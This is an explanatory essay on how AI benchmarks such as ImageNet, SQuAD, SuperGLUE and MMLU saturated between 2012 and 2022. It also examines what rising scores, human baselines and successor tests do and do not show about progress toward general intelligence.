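# Benchmark saturation from 2012 to 2022 and what it shows about progress toward general intelligence

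## What benchmarks, saturation and general intelligence mean

A benchmark, or shared test, is saturated when the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems score so near the top that researchers can no longer use it to rank them. This happened repeatedly between 2012 and 2022. Systems that recognise objects in photographs or answer questions about a passage of text matched the scores of the people who took the same tests, often within a few years, and researchers responded by building harder tests.

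Hardly anyone disputes that benchmark scores rose from 2012 to 2022, but people disagree about what the rise shows. Some see the run of saturated tests as evidence of progress toward general intelligence. Others think the systems learned narrow skills by training on large amounts of data. Still others think no finite test could settle the question. Much of the disagreement comes from loose use of a few terms, which this section defines.

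### Data, task and metric

A benchmark consists of a dataset that represents some task and a metric, a scoring rule that summarizes a system's successes and failures as a single number. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a community of researchers has to adopt the test as a shared way of comparing methods. MNIST, a classic example, consists of small grey images of handwritten digits. The task is to name the digit, and the metric is accuracy, the share of images that a system names correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

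Benchmark builders usually split the data in two. A system learns from the training set, and researchers then score it on a test set that it has not seen, for the same reason that a teacher does not put last night's homework on the exam. Suppose that a system f faces n test items, each with an input x_i and a correct answer y_i, and that ℓ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The measured error is then

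(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i),

which is just the fraction of items that the system got wrong. Researchers want to know something slightly different, the expected error: the fraction that the system would get wrong on an endless supply of new items from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that together license the move from measured error to expected error. The test items must be independent of the system, so that nobody has trained on them. They must be independent random draws from one source. And there must be enough of them.

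Even when every condition holds, the researcher has learned only how well the system handles more items of the same kind.

### The common task framework

AI researchers adopted this style of testing partly to curb overclaiming. In the 1960s John R. Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed American research on machine translation and judged that its practitioners had pursued glamorous theories at the expense of working systems. Funding for the research then collapsed. Computer vision had a similar embarrassment in 1966, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer and the work took much longer.

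In the second half of the 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, backed speech recognition and then machine translation under new rules that researchers now call the common task framework. The organisers publish training data with the correct answers, and teams compete on the same prediction problem. A neutral scorer runs each entry against hidden test data and reports the result. In translation, for instance, a team at IBM worked from Canadian parliamentary records in English and French, while the US standards institute NIST held the hidden data and refereed. The speech programme produced TIMIT, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, places among the first widely used benchmarks.

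Raji and colleagues recount that researchers had updated their results about twice a year before the framework, but with it they could test an idea every hour and see small improvements that nobody would have noticed before. Something like saturation was present from the start, because error rates tended to fall by a fairly steady percentage each year until they flattened out at a level that depended on the task and the quality of the data.

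Later benchmarks kept the competition but often dropped the hidden test set. According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, statisticians prescribe locking test data in a vault, but machine learning researchers posted it on the internet. SuperGLUE, a 2019 collection of ten English language-understanding tasks, did keep its test answers private. Researchers also began to make broader claims based on scores. A good score in DARPA's contests meant that a system was better at transcribing speech or translating documents. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out the irony that benchmarks were introduced to replace broad talk of general intelligence with narrow, checkable problems, and researchers now use benchmark scores to support such talk.

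### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, the highest score the benchmark allows in practice.

To see why both matter, suppose that the five best systems score between 96% and 97% on a test of 500 questions. With that many questions, luck in which ones are chosen typically moves a score by nearly a point. A fresh set of 500 could easily reorder the five, and a better system would have almost no room to pull ahead, so the benchmark is saturated. Now suppose that the five best systems score between 31% and 32%. They are just as hard to rank, but two thirds of the test remains unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. It may reflect a limit of current methods, noise, or a fault in the test, and a new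 method may break the tie. They concede that the line is hard to draw in practice because good estimates of a benchmark's ceiling are rare. The numerical index based on their definition uses the best score to date instead.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found a reading-comprehension item whose passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is "true", so a careful reader who answers "false" loses the point. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that, because crowdworkers wrote most of these datasets under limited quality control, there is no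 reason to expect that a perfect score is achievable.

Passing the human score is different from saturation. If people average 85% on a test and the leading systems score 95%, 90% and 86%, all three systems have beaten the human average, but the test will still easily rank them if it has enough questions.

### The human baseline

A human baseline is the score that a particular group of people achieved under particular conditions. Headlines about "human-level" AI tend to leave out the group and the conditions, which can affect the comparison more than the systems do.

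The clearest illustration comes from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), which introduced a benchmark of competition problems. Its creators gave 20 of the problems to a few university students. One student who did not like mathematics got 40%. Another, who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, got 90%, and lost the remaining points to slips of arithmetic. A system that scores 60% is comfortably superhuman or well below human level, depending on which of them it is up against. (With only 20 problems, each one is worth five points, so even these figures are rough.)

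The language benchmarks of the period mostly relied on crowdworkers for their human baselines, which Declerck and colleagues examined in detail. IBM's Deep Blue had played Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, but SuperGLUE compared the best systems with people whom researchers had hired online, at reported rates from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others. Systems answered the full test set, while on most tasks people answered a random sample of 100 questions, which in one case was 3% of the test. On one two-choice task, the human error rate was 18.2%, and nobody reported what the annotators had earned.

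Declerck and colleagues conclude that the comparisons were unfair to humans. That is probably right for the badly paid tasks, but one common practice favors humans. For many SuperGLUE tasks, the "human" score is the majority vote of five people. If each person answers 80% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority vote is right about 94% of the time. The true gain is smaller because people tend to get the same questions wrong, but a system that scores below such a baseline may well beat every individual who contributed to it. On another SuperGLUE task, researchers averaged the individual scores instead, so the meaning of the human baseline varies within the benchmark.

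### Three senses of general intelligence

The word "general" causes more confusion than any of this because it has three senses. In the breadth sense, a system is generally intelligent to the extent that it is competent across a wide range of tasks. In the learning sense, which the AI researcher François Chollet has made precise, a system is generally intelligent to the extent that it learns new skills efficiently from little experience. The statistical sense comes from human psychology. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use factor analysis to extract a single "general factor" that accounts for much of the variation in scores.

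A system can be general in one of these senses but not the other. Suppose a company picks 500 tasks, from filling in tax forms to translating Portuguese, and trains a system called Almanac on a million worked examples of each. Almanac scores 95% on new items from any of the 500 tasks, so it is impressively general in the breadth sense. Then someone teaches it a card game that is not on the list. After a thousand rounds Almanac still makes illegal moves, while a ten-year-old plays a decent game after three. Almanac does badly in the learning sense and the child does well, even though the child could do almost none of the 500 tasks.

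A general factor describes how scores vary across a population of test-takers, so testing Almanac alone can't reveal one. Suppose researchers also test fifty rival systems. If the rivals that are good at tax forms are usually good at Portuguese too, then one dimension summarises much of the table of scores, and Almanac is near the top of it. But each rival may instead be good at whatever its builders happened to buy examples of, so that a score on tax forms doesn't predict a score on Portuguese. Then there is no general factor for Almanac to be high on, although its breadth and its skill at cards are the same in both cases.

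Real definitions of general intelligence differ in much the same way. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems already have artificial general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper checked this claim against several families of published definitions. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on skill acquisition or on comparing a system's whole profile of mental abilities with a person's. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts deserve some caution. Even without those verdicts, the definitions describe different things, so more data about the systems will not make them converge.

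### Construct validity

The written exam for a driving licence may be an excellent measure of whether people know the rules of the road, but it is a poor measure of whether they can drive. It doesn't test skills such as steering, so a learner who has memorised the question bank can get full marks without being able to park. The result can also depend on reading speed, which is irrelevant to driving ability, so a good driver who reads slowly may fail.

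Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. As with the driving exam, the same score can be good evidence for one claim and bad evidence for another, so it makes little sense to call a test valid without saying what for.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, connects an ability to a task and the task to a metric. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric counts answers that exactly match the key. Either connection could fail. A system might recognise the type of problem without reasoning, or reason correctly but write the answer in the wrong format.

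Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks, and found that 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. The other benchmarks may still be valid, but their articles did not show it. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest cannot tell whether the leading models are effectively tied. The review covers articles from 2018 to 2024, mostly from the later years, so its figures describe recent practice better than that of the early 2010s.

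### The inference in dispute

With these terms in place, the argument from saturated benchmarks to general intelligence looks like this:

1. Scores on the benchmark rose.
2. Therefore, the ability that the benchmark tests rose.
3. Therefore, general intelligence rose.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the inference from scores to capabilities to a bridge of several spans, an image borrowed from educational testing theory. If one span fails, the argument fails, and more abstract conclusions need more spans. To infer a hidden trait such as reasoning from scores, they argue, researchers also need a theory of what the trait is and how it relates to other traits, and no such theory for language models has yet passed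 rigorous tests.

The evidence needed to infer improved general intelligence from an improved ability depends on the sense of "general". For the breadth sense, it may be enough to repeat the argument for many different abilities. The learning sense requires evidence of how much experience each gain required, which a score does not include. The statistical sense requires results from many systems on many tests, and some reason to think that the shared dimension is an ability rather than, say, the size of the builders' budgets.

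Those who see progress toward general intelligence accept the whole argument and rely on the number and variety of benchmarks that systems have mastered. Those who see narrow skill can grant that systems got better at the tasks but deny that this is strong evidence of general intelligence, because enough data would produce the same improvement without it. Those who distrust finite tests think that no collection of tasks, however large, could establish general intelligence. Many of them object to an earlier step in the argument because they think "language understanding" is too vague for any dataset to represent.

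## The record from 2012 to 2022

"AI passed the human score" meant different things on different benchmarks. In one case the human was a single well-practised annotator, in others a group of crowdworkers, and in one a world-class professional. Most of the winning systems had trained on thousands or millions of examples of the task being tested, though some of the best systems towards the end of the decade had not.

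### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs labeled by crowdworkers. Starting in 2010, researchers ran an annual contest on a part of it with 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to letter openers, and about 1.2 million training images. A photograph of a kitchen may contain a dozen objects but has only one official label, so each system could make five guesses per image. The main metric, top-5 error, is the share of images for which all five guesses are wrong.

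The winner in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%. In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet won with 16.4%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. AlexNet learned visual features from the pixels, whereas its rivals relied on features that engineers had designed by hand. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that by 2014 all the top contestants relied heavily on networks of this kind. The winner that year, GoogLeNet, had an error rate of 6.7%.

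Russakovsky and colleagues also measured the human error rate. They built an interface that showed a test image next to a list of the 1,000 categories, each with 13 example photographs, and asked a person to pick five categories. Untrained people struggled because they did not know which categories existed, so the researchers relied on two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with an error rate of 5.1%. The other practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 test images with an error rate of 12.0%.

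The 5.1% error rate became the human baseline. If researchers had used the second annotator's score instead, machines would have passed "human level" in 2013, when the winning error rate was 11.7%. Counting an image as correct when either annotator got it right would have set a stricter baseline and a later date. On the 204 images that both people labelled, that method gives an accuracy of 97.6%, compared with 95.1% for GoogLeNet.

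In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human figure of 5.1%. On 1,500 images, that gap amounts to two or three images. The human figure typically varies by about 0.6 percentage points depending on which 1,500 images the annotator sees, several times the gap, so the result is effectively a tie with one careful person. It also required combining six networks, the best of which had an error of 5.71% on its own.

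Later models beat the human figure by a wider margin. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), ResNet won the 2015 contest with an error rate of 3.57% and SENet won in 2017 with 2.25%, after which the organisers retired the classification track. SENet's error rate was nearly three points below the human figure, a gap that luck cannot explain. The textbook credits ResNet with first beating the human figure, which is true of contest winners but overlooks the February result.

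Whether machines recognised images better than people depended on the images. More than a third of the practised annotator's errors involved fine distinctions, such as those among the contest's 120 or so breeds of dog. Another quarter came from not realising that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet seldom confused breeds, but it had trouble with small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, and drawings or toys, which gave the annotator almost no trouble. The annotator and his colleagues warned that their result did not show that machines recognise objects better than people in general.

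Progress on ImageNet continued for years after the contest ended but became very slow. The best system in 2022 classified 91.0% of images correctly with one guess per image, 0.1 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI Index.

### Atari and Go

The Arcade Learning Environment, from 2013, is a set of Atari 2600 video games. Its creators wanted to test general competence, and they liked that other people had designed the games because this kept the experimenters' biases out.

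In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained the first deep Q-network on seven Atari games. The network looks at the last four frames of the screen and estimates how many points will eventually follow each possible action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, to discover new tactics. It then corrects its estimates using the points it scored. The agent beat all earlier learning methods on six games and an expert human player on three. The researchers used the same design and settings for every game but trained a separate network for each.

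Games award points on very different scales, so researchers convert each result into a human-normalised score,

(agent − random) / (human − random),

where "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random. A score of 100% matches the human tester. Averages of these scores can be badly misleading. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, give the example of MuZero, an earlier agent that scored 27,469% on the game Beam Rider and did no better than random play on Venture. Its mean over 57 games was 5,661%, yet it beat the human baseline on only 51 of them. They therefore also capped every game at 100% before averaging, so that brilliance at one game could not make up for failure at another. MuZero's capped average was 89.9%.

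Agent57 scored 100% by this measure, making it the first agent of its kind to beat the human baseline on all 57 games. It beat the baseline on the first 51 within 5 billion frames of play, but the last game, Skiing, took 78 billion. The only reward in Skiing comes at the end of the run, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier moves slowed it down.

The 78 billion frames come to about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. The human tester DeepMind compared with its 2015 agent had practised each game for about two hours. By 2022, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) needed only 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play, to pass the baseline on every game. This drop in the amount of play needed is the more interesting result for general intelligence in the learning sense, but the headline score doesn't show it because it was 57 out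 of 57 both times.

The human baseline also varies in quality from game to game. In Skiing, the human score was about 92% of the way from random play to the best possible score, which helps to explain why agents took so long to beat it. In games where agents scored dozens of times the human score, the tester was evidently far from the best possible score. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues concede that the baseline may underestimate what people can do.

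Go provided a much more demanding comparison. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned from about 30 million positions in human games and then from playing against itself. Go has no answer key, so it has no score ceiling like ImageNet's. Researchers can still rank programs that beat every human by having them play each other, so programs passed the human level in Go without saturating it as a benchmark.

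### Reading and language understanding

SQuAD 1.1, from 2016, has more than 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia. Each answer is a string of words in the passage. Researchers score systems on exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer, and on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. A simple baseline scored 51% on F1 at launch, while people scored 91.2%.

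In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft beat the human exact-match score of 82.3% on SQuAD by less than half a point. Humans still scored higher on F1 until October 2018, when Google's BERT scored 93.2%. Either date is defensible as the point when machines passed people on SQuAD, and news coverage used the January date.

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 had an answer in its passage, so systems never had to recognize when a passage lacked the answer. SQuAD 2.0, released in June 2018, added more than 50,000 questions with no answer. At launch, the best system had an F1 score of 66.3%, compared with 89.5% for people. A system passed the human score in March 2019. In 2020, researchers at the National University of Singapore responded to the saturation of reading tests with ReClor, a set of logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. By 2022, the best score on ReClor was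 80.6%, according to the AI Index.

GLUE, released in 2018, combines nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its overall score is an unweighted average of the task scores, a choice that the article *State-of-the-Art* describes as somewhat arbitrary.

BERT sped up progress on GLUE, as it had on SQuAD. Google first trained it to predict missing words in a large body of ordinary, unlabelled text, then trained it a little further on labelled examples of each task, a step known as fine-tuning. The best score at GLUE's launch was about 70, and a fine-tuned system passed the human baseline of 87.1 in June 2019.

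SuperGLUE, a harder benchmark from the team behind GLUE, had already come out the month before. The overall score on its eight tasks started at 71.5, against a human baseline of 89.8. *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 post by the company Contextual AI, reports that SuperGLUE saturated even faster than GLUE. That depends on whether saturation means approaching the human baseline or passing it. Google's T5 scored 88.9 within five months, less than a point below the baseline, but no system passed it until January 2021, about twenty months after launch. By 2022 the best score was 91.3. That 1.5-point lead is weak evidence that the systems read better than people, because the baseline came from crowdworkers and the tests have known errors in their answer keys.

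### From fine-tuning to prompting

Every winner up to this point had trained on the task it won. That changed after 2020, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 made few-shot evaluation popular, in which researchers put a handful of examples in the model's prompt and do not train it further on the task.

MMLU, released in September 2020, suits this style of testing. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from microeconomics to mathematics. It was partly a response to the complaint that GLUE and SuperGLUE did not test whether models could apply knowledge across fields. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. By the end of 2022 the best reported score was 75.2%, from Flan-PaLM, which Google had fine-tuned on a large collection of tasks that excluded MMLU.

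Crowdworkers scored 34.5% on MMLU, which GPT-3 exceeded from the start. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced the benchmark, estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, based partly on the scores of top candidates on real exams. No system had reached that level by the end of 2022.

MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, came out in March 2021. The best model at launch scored 6.9%, even after training on similar problems. In June 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50.3%, far above what forecasters had expected. Google had trained Minerva further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, showed it four worked examples in the prompt, and took its most common answer across many attempts at each problem. Minerva's score was above the 40% scored by a student who disliked mathematics, but far below the 90% scored by an Olympiad medallist.

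BIG-bench, published in June 2022, was the most ambitious attempt to build a benchmark that models would not quickly saturate. Its 442 authors, from 132 institutions, contributed 204 tasks on subjects from linguistics and biology to social bias and software development. The models in the launch paper scored well below the average human rater. In the same year Google's PaLM, with five examples in the prompt, scored higher overall than the average rater on a subset of 58 tasks, but lower than the best raters.

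The table lists the dates. A system counts as trained on the task if researchers used examples of that task to adjust the system itself, but not if the examples appeared only in a prompt.

| Benchmark | Launch | First score | Human baseline | When a system passed it | Trained on the task? | Successor by end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest (top-5 error) | 2010 | 28.2% | 5.1% | February 2015 | Yes | Re-collected test sets (2019) |
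| Atari | 2013 | Deep Q-network above an expert on 3 of 7 games | Human score on each game | March 2020, all 57 games | Yes, each game separately | Procgen (2019), with levels that change |
| Go | Not a dataset | 5–0 against the European champion (October 2015) | Lee Sedol | March 2016 | Yes | None |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 2016 | 51% | 91.2% | October 2018 (exact match: January 2018) | Yes | SQuAD 2.0 |
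| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 2018 | 66.3% | 89.5% | March 2019 | Yes | ReClor (2020), among others |
| GLUE | 2018 | About 70 | 87.1 | June 2019 | Yes | SuperGLUE |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 | Yes | MMLU and BIG-bench, in part |
| MMLU | 2020 | 43.9% | 34.5% (crowdworkers), 89.8% (experts, estimated) | Experts: not by end of 2022 (best 75.2%) | No | None |
| MATH | 2021 | 6.9% | 40% to 90% | Lower figure: June 2022. Upper: not by end of 2022 | No, but trained on other mathematical text | None |
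| BIG-bench | 2022 | Below the average rater | Average and best raters | Not on the full set by end of 2022 | No | BIG-bench Hard (2022) |

### How typical the famous cases are

Most people who have seen this history have seen it as a single chart. Its makers first published it in 2021 with Dynabench, a platform for tests that keep changing, and then updated it in the Contextual AI post. Each benchmark is a line that climbs steeply to human level, and the recent lines are generally steeper than the old ones. To put every benchmark on the same axis, the post rescales a score X as

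(X − human) / |start − human|,

where "start" is the best baseline result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line therefore begins at −1 and reaches 0 at the human baseline. By this formula, SuperGLUE stood at about +0.08 at the end of 2022 and MMLU, measured against the expert estimate, at about −0.32.

The formula is reasonable enough, but the choice of benchmarks is a problem. The post draws on well-known tests, and tests become well known partly because many strong teams compete on them. This leaves open what happened on lesser-known tests.

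*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using data from Papers With Code, a public repository of benchmark results. Only 1,935 of these, or 51%, had results from three or more dates. The rest had too few results to show a trend, and they went unsaturated because hardly anybody used them. Across the whole repository, the top 10% of language datasets were used in as many papers as the other 90% combined.

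Ott and colleagues then looked at how the record score on each benchmark changed over time. They kept only histories with at least five successive records over at least a year, which left 1,079 trajectories from 654 benchmarks. (A benchmark with several metrics has several trajectories.) An algorithm sorted the trajectories into three groups by shape:

| Shape | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
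| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Saturation or stagnation: an early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% |

Only about a third of the benchmarks with enough results to draw a curve showed the quick rise and flat top of the popular picture. Steady growth was more common, and the paper illustrates it with ImageNet, the standard example of a benchmark that machines mastered. The third group, more than a fifth of the curves, stayed flat and then rose sharply, which is evidence against the idea that a flat curve shows a method has hit its limit.

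The popular picture has some basis, however. Ott and colleagues conclude that a significant fraction of benchmarks quickly approach saturation or stagnation, and that this effect was especially marked in recent years, but their data show that it did not happen everywhere.

### What the trajectories cannot show

The second group combines saturation and stagnation. To compare curves, Ott and colleagues rescaled each one so that its lowest record became 0 and its highest became 1. Suppose the records on one benchmark are 80%, 95%, 98%, 99% and 100%, and on another 40%, 55%, 58%, 59% and 60%. After rescaling, both become 0, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, so the method cannot distinguish the first benchmark, which is saturated, from the second, which is stagnant with two fifths of the test unsolved.

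Ott and colleagues know this. They would have preferred to set a floor and a ceiling for each benchmark by hand, using trivial programs for the one and human experts for the other, but like Akhtar and colleagues they had to fall back on the best result to date. In their maps of progress, the size of the i-th improvement is

r_i = (R_i − R_(i−1)) / (M − A),

where R_i is the new record, R_(i−1) the old one, A the first result and M the best so far. In the stagnant example, the step from 40% to 55% counts as 75% of all progress. If a new method later scores 90%, the same step shrinks to 30%, and the curve now looks like a long stagnation followed by a burst. The counts in the table are thus a snapshot from 2022 at the latest, and some of the "saturated" curves may since have changed groups.

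Reporting is also incomplete. Ott and colleagues checked a random sample of 365 papers that cited one of 20 datasets, and found 14 that reported a new record. That implies about 291 record-setting papers for those datasets, of which Papers With Code had 95, or roughly a third. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could easily be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Missing records may make steady growth look like a sudden jump, or make a benchmark look abandoned when researchers were still improving on it.

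### The slowdown at the end of the decade

The AI Index's 2023 report found that yearly gains had become small on the 23 well-known benchmarks it followed. The median improvement over the previous year was 4%, compared with 42.4% since each benchmark's launch. Sixteen of the benchmarks improved by less than 5% that year. The report dropped SQuAD because nobody had posted a new record.

The two medians differ less than they appear to, because the second covers several years. For a five-year-old benchmark, a total gain of 42.4% is about 7% a year, so a 4% gain in one year means progress slowed but continued.

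The slowdown is also hard to interpret because these are relative changes in the score, and a score near its ceiling has little room to grow. A system that improves from 98% to 99% has halved its errors, but its score has risen by only about 1%. Some of the small gains are surely of this kind. Others are not. On SST-5, a benchmark in which systems sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment, the best accuracy in 2022 was still only 59.8%, nine years after the benchmark appeared. The median does not distinguish between tests with little room left for improvement and tasks on which systems had stopped improving.

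## Why harder benchmarks keep being introduced

Researchers introduce new benchmarks because systems have improved, but also because the old answer key was wrong or the old questions were flawed, and sometimes because creating a test that current systems fail can help their careers. A successor benchmark is therefore evidence of progress only if progress made it necessary.

### Lost resolution near the ceiling

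When two systems both score close to 100%, a test needs many questions to show which is better. If a new system halves the error rate on a 1,000-question test from 4% to 2%, the gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, the amount it typically varies by chance with the choice of questions. Researchers can then be fairly confident that the new system is better. If the rate falls from 2% to 1%, the gap is only 1.8 standard errors, and from 1% to 0.5% it is 1.3, which chance could easily produce. Each halving may be equally hard to achieve, but detecting the last one by the usual criterion of 1.96 standard errors would take about 2,300 questions.

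*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) cites this kind of saturation as the reason for building a new test. The leading models had scored above 90% on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn the point into a small model. The power of question j to separate the leading systems is

d_j = φ(θ_j − c) × (1 − z_j),

where θ_j is the question's difficulty and c is the capability of the leading systems. The function φ is largest when the two are equal, because a question that every system answers correctly separates nobody, and neither does one that every system fails. The term z_j runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become, for example because it appeared in training data. The value of the whole benchmark is a weighted sum of these terms. As c rises, more and more questions fall behind it, so even a flawless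 benchmark stops being useful eventually.

Esposito and Zhang assume the shape of φ rather than measuring it, though anyone who has set an exam will find it plausible. They also assume that the cost of writing a question rises faster and faster as the question gets harder, because fewer people can write it.

### Wrong answers in the key

Some benchmarks saturate early because their answer keys contain mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 6% of the labels were wrong in ImageNet's validation set, the public images on which researchers usually test their systems. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced new labels that allowed an image to have more than one right answer. Recent systems' gains were substantially smaller on the new labels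 than on the old ones. Part of the late progress on ImageNet therefore came from systems getting better at predicting what the original labellers had written.

The same problem affects how to interpret a score of 90% on MMLU. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the benchmark's questions contain an error. A system that knew every correct answer might therefore score only about 94%, and a system that scored higher would have to match some of the mistakes in the answer key.

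Akhtar and colleagues looked at 60 language-model benchmarks and found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers, contamination and ambiguous questions, in 40 of them. The faulty benchmarks were more often saturated, but they were also older, at 51.5 months on average compared with 30.9 for the rest. It is therefore unclear whether the faults sped up saturation or people had had longer to find them.

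### Questions written against a live system

Other successors repair a flaw in the questions, as SQuAD 2.0 did by adding questions with no answer. Dynabench, launched in 2020, made such repairs routine. A person types questions to a live model and tries to make it fail, and other people check that the intended answers are right. Questions that fool the model and pass this check go into the next test. Researchers can also train the next model on them, and people then try to fool that model.

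Suppose a system classifies film reviews as positive or negative mostly by counting gloomy words. A fixed test may never reveal this flaw, but a person suspecting it can check at once by entering "not a dull moment, and I was sad when it ended". Akhtar and colleagues suggest that a test that keeps changing is harder to optimise against, though this is a qualitative observation, not one of their statistical results.

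Adversarially collected questions are chosen because one particular model gets them wrong. That model is therefore guaranteed a low score, and a rival may score higher only because nobody was trying to fool it. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* argues that adversarial collection does not address the main causes of bad benchmarks, essentially because a test can be difficult without measuring the ability its designers had in mind.

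### Rewards for a test that systems fail

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 academic questions, and nearly 1,000 experts contributed to it. Its organisers, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, paid people to write questions that current systems could not answer. They considered a question only if several leading models had already failed it. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question made it into the test could also become a co-author of the paper.

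More often the reward is attention. Tom Adamczewski builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. He said on an Epoch AI podcast that if every other benchmark were saturated, it would be hugely valuable to be the one team with a test that wasn't.

Esposito and Zhang argue that producers nonetheless spend too little on good measurement. If another $100,000 of checking would be worth $300,000 to everyone who relies on a benchmark, but its producer would capture only $60,000 of that, the producer will not pay for it. This is compatible with Adamczewski's point if credit goes mainly to new tests. Researchers get a paper and a leaderboard for a new benchmark but much less for correcting an old one, which probably leads them to replace tests they could have repaired.

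### The AI effect and the moving goalposts

The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that once a machine solves a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence, a pattern known as the AI effect. In a popular version attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, for instance, critics said it had merely searched through enormous numbers of moves.

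Ideas about what to test have also changed in recent years. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to report results. After 2023 the companies adopted many new tests of mathematics, programming and tool use, but none of reading comprehension or common sense. This may be an example of the AI effect. It may also be because the companies had started to sell programming tools.

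The AI effect is the basis of a familiar complaint that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. The usual reply is that an instrument needs a new range when the quantity it measures exceeds the old one. Similarly, parents who replace baby scales that stop at 20 kilograms are not denying that their child has grown.

There are good reasons to introduce a harder test after systems master an old one, but they don't justify every change people make at that point. It is fair to accuse people of shifting their standard only if they said in advance that a certain score would show intelligence and then withdrew the claim. Phan and colleagues said in advance that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself show "artificial general intelligence", so a sceptic who says the same after a system scores 95% has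 not shifted the standard.

Even withdrawing the claim that a task requires general intelligence can be reasonable. Many people once thought that only a generally intelligent machine could play chess at the highest level. Deep Blue played at that level but could do almost nothing else, which gave them good reason to change their minds. Someone who withdraws such a claim only because a machine can now do the task is reasoning in a circle.

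### The designer's choice of difficulty

How quickly a benchmark saturates depends partly on how fast AI is improving and partly on how difficult the designers made it, which they decide with current systems in mind. Charts of saturated benchmarks therefore don't measure the speed of AI progress alone.

In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) advise designers to create benchmarks on which the leading models initially score between 0.1% and 10%. They consider a benchmark already obsolete if the best model starts at 80%. They also cite a more drastic recommendation from Ofir Press, a co-creator of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, that questions should be so hard that models could improve threefold and still score zero.

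Suppose systems master one new level of difficulty each year. A test with questions spread over the next four levels would last four years, while a test limited to the next level would last one. If designers switched from the first kind of test to the second, benchmarks would saturate four times as fast even though systems were improving at the same rate.

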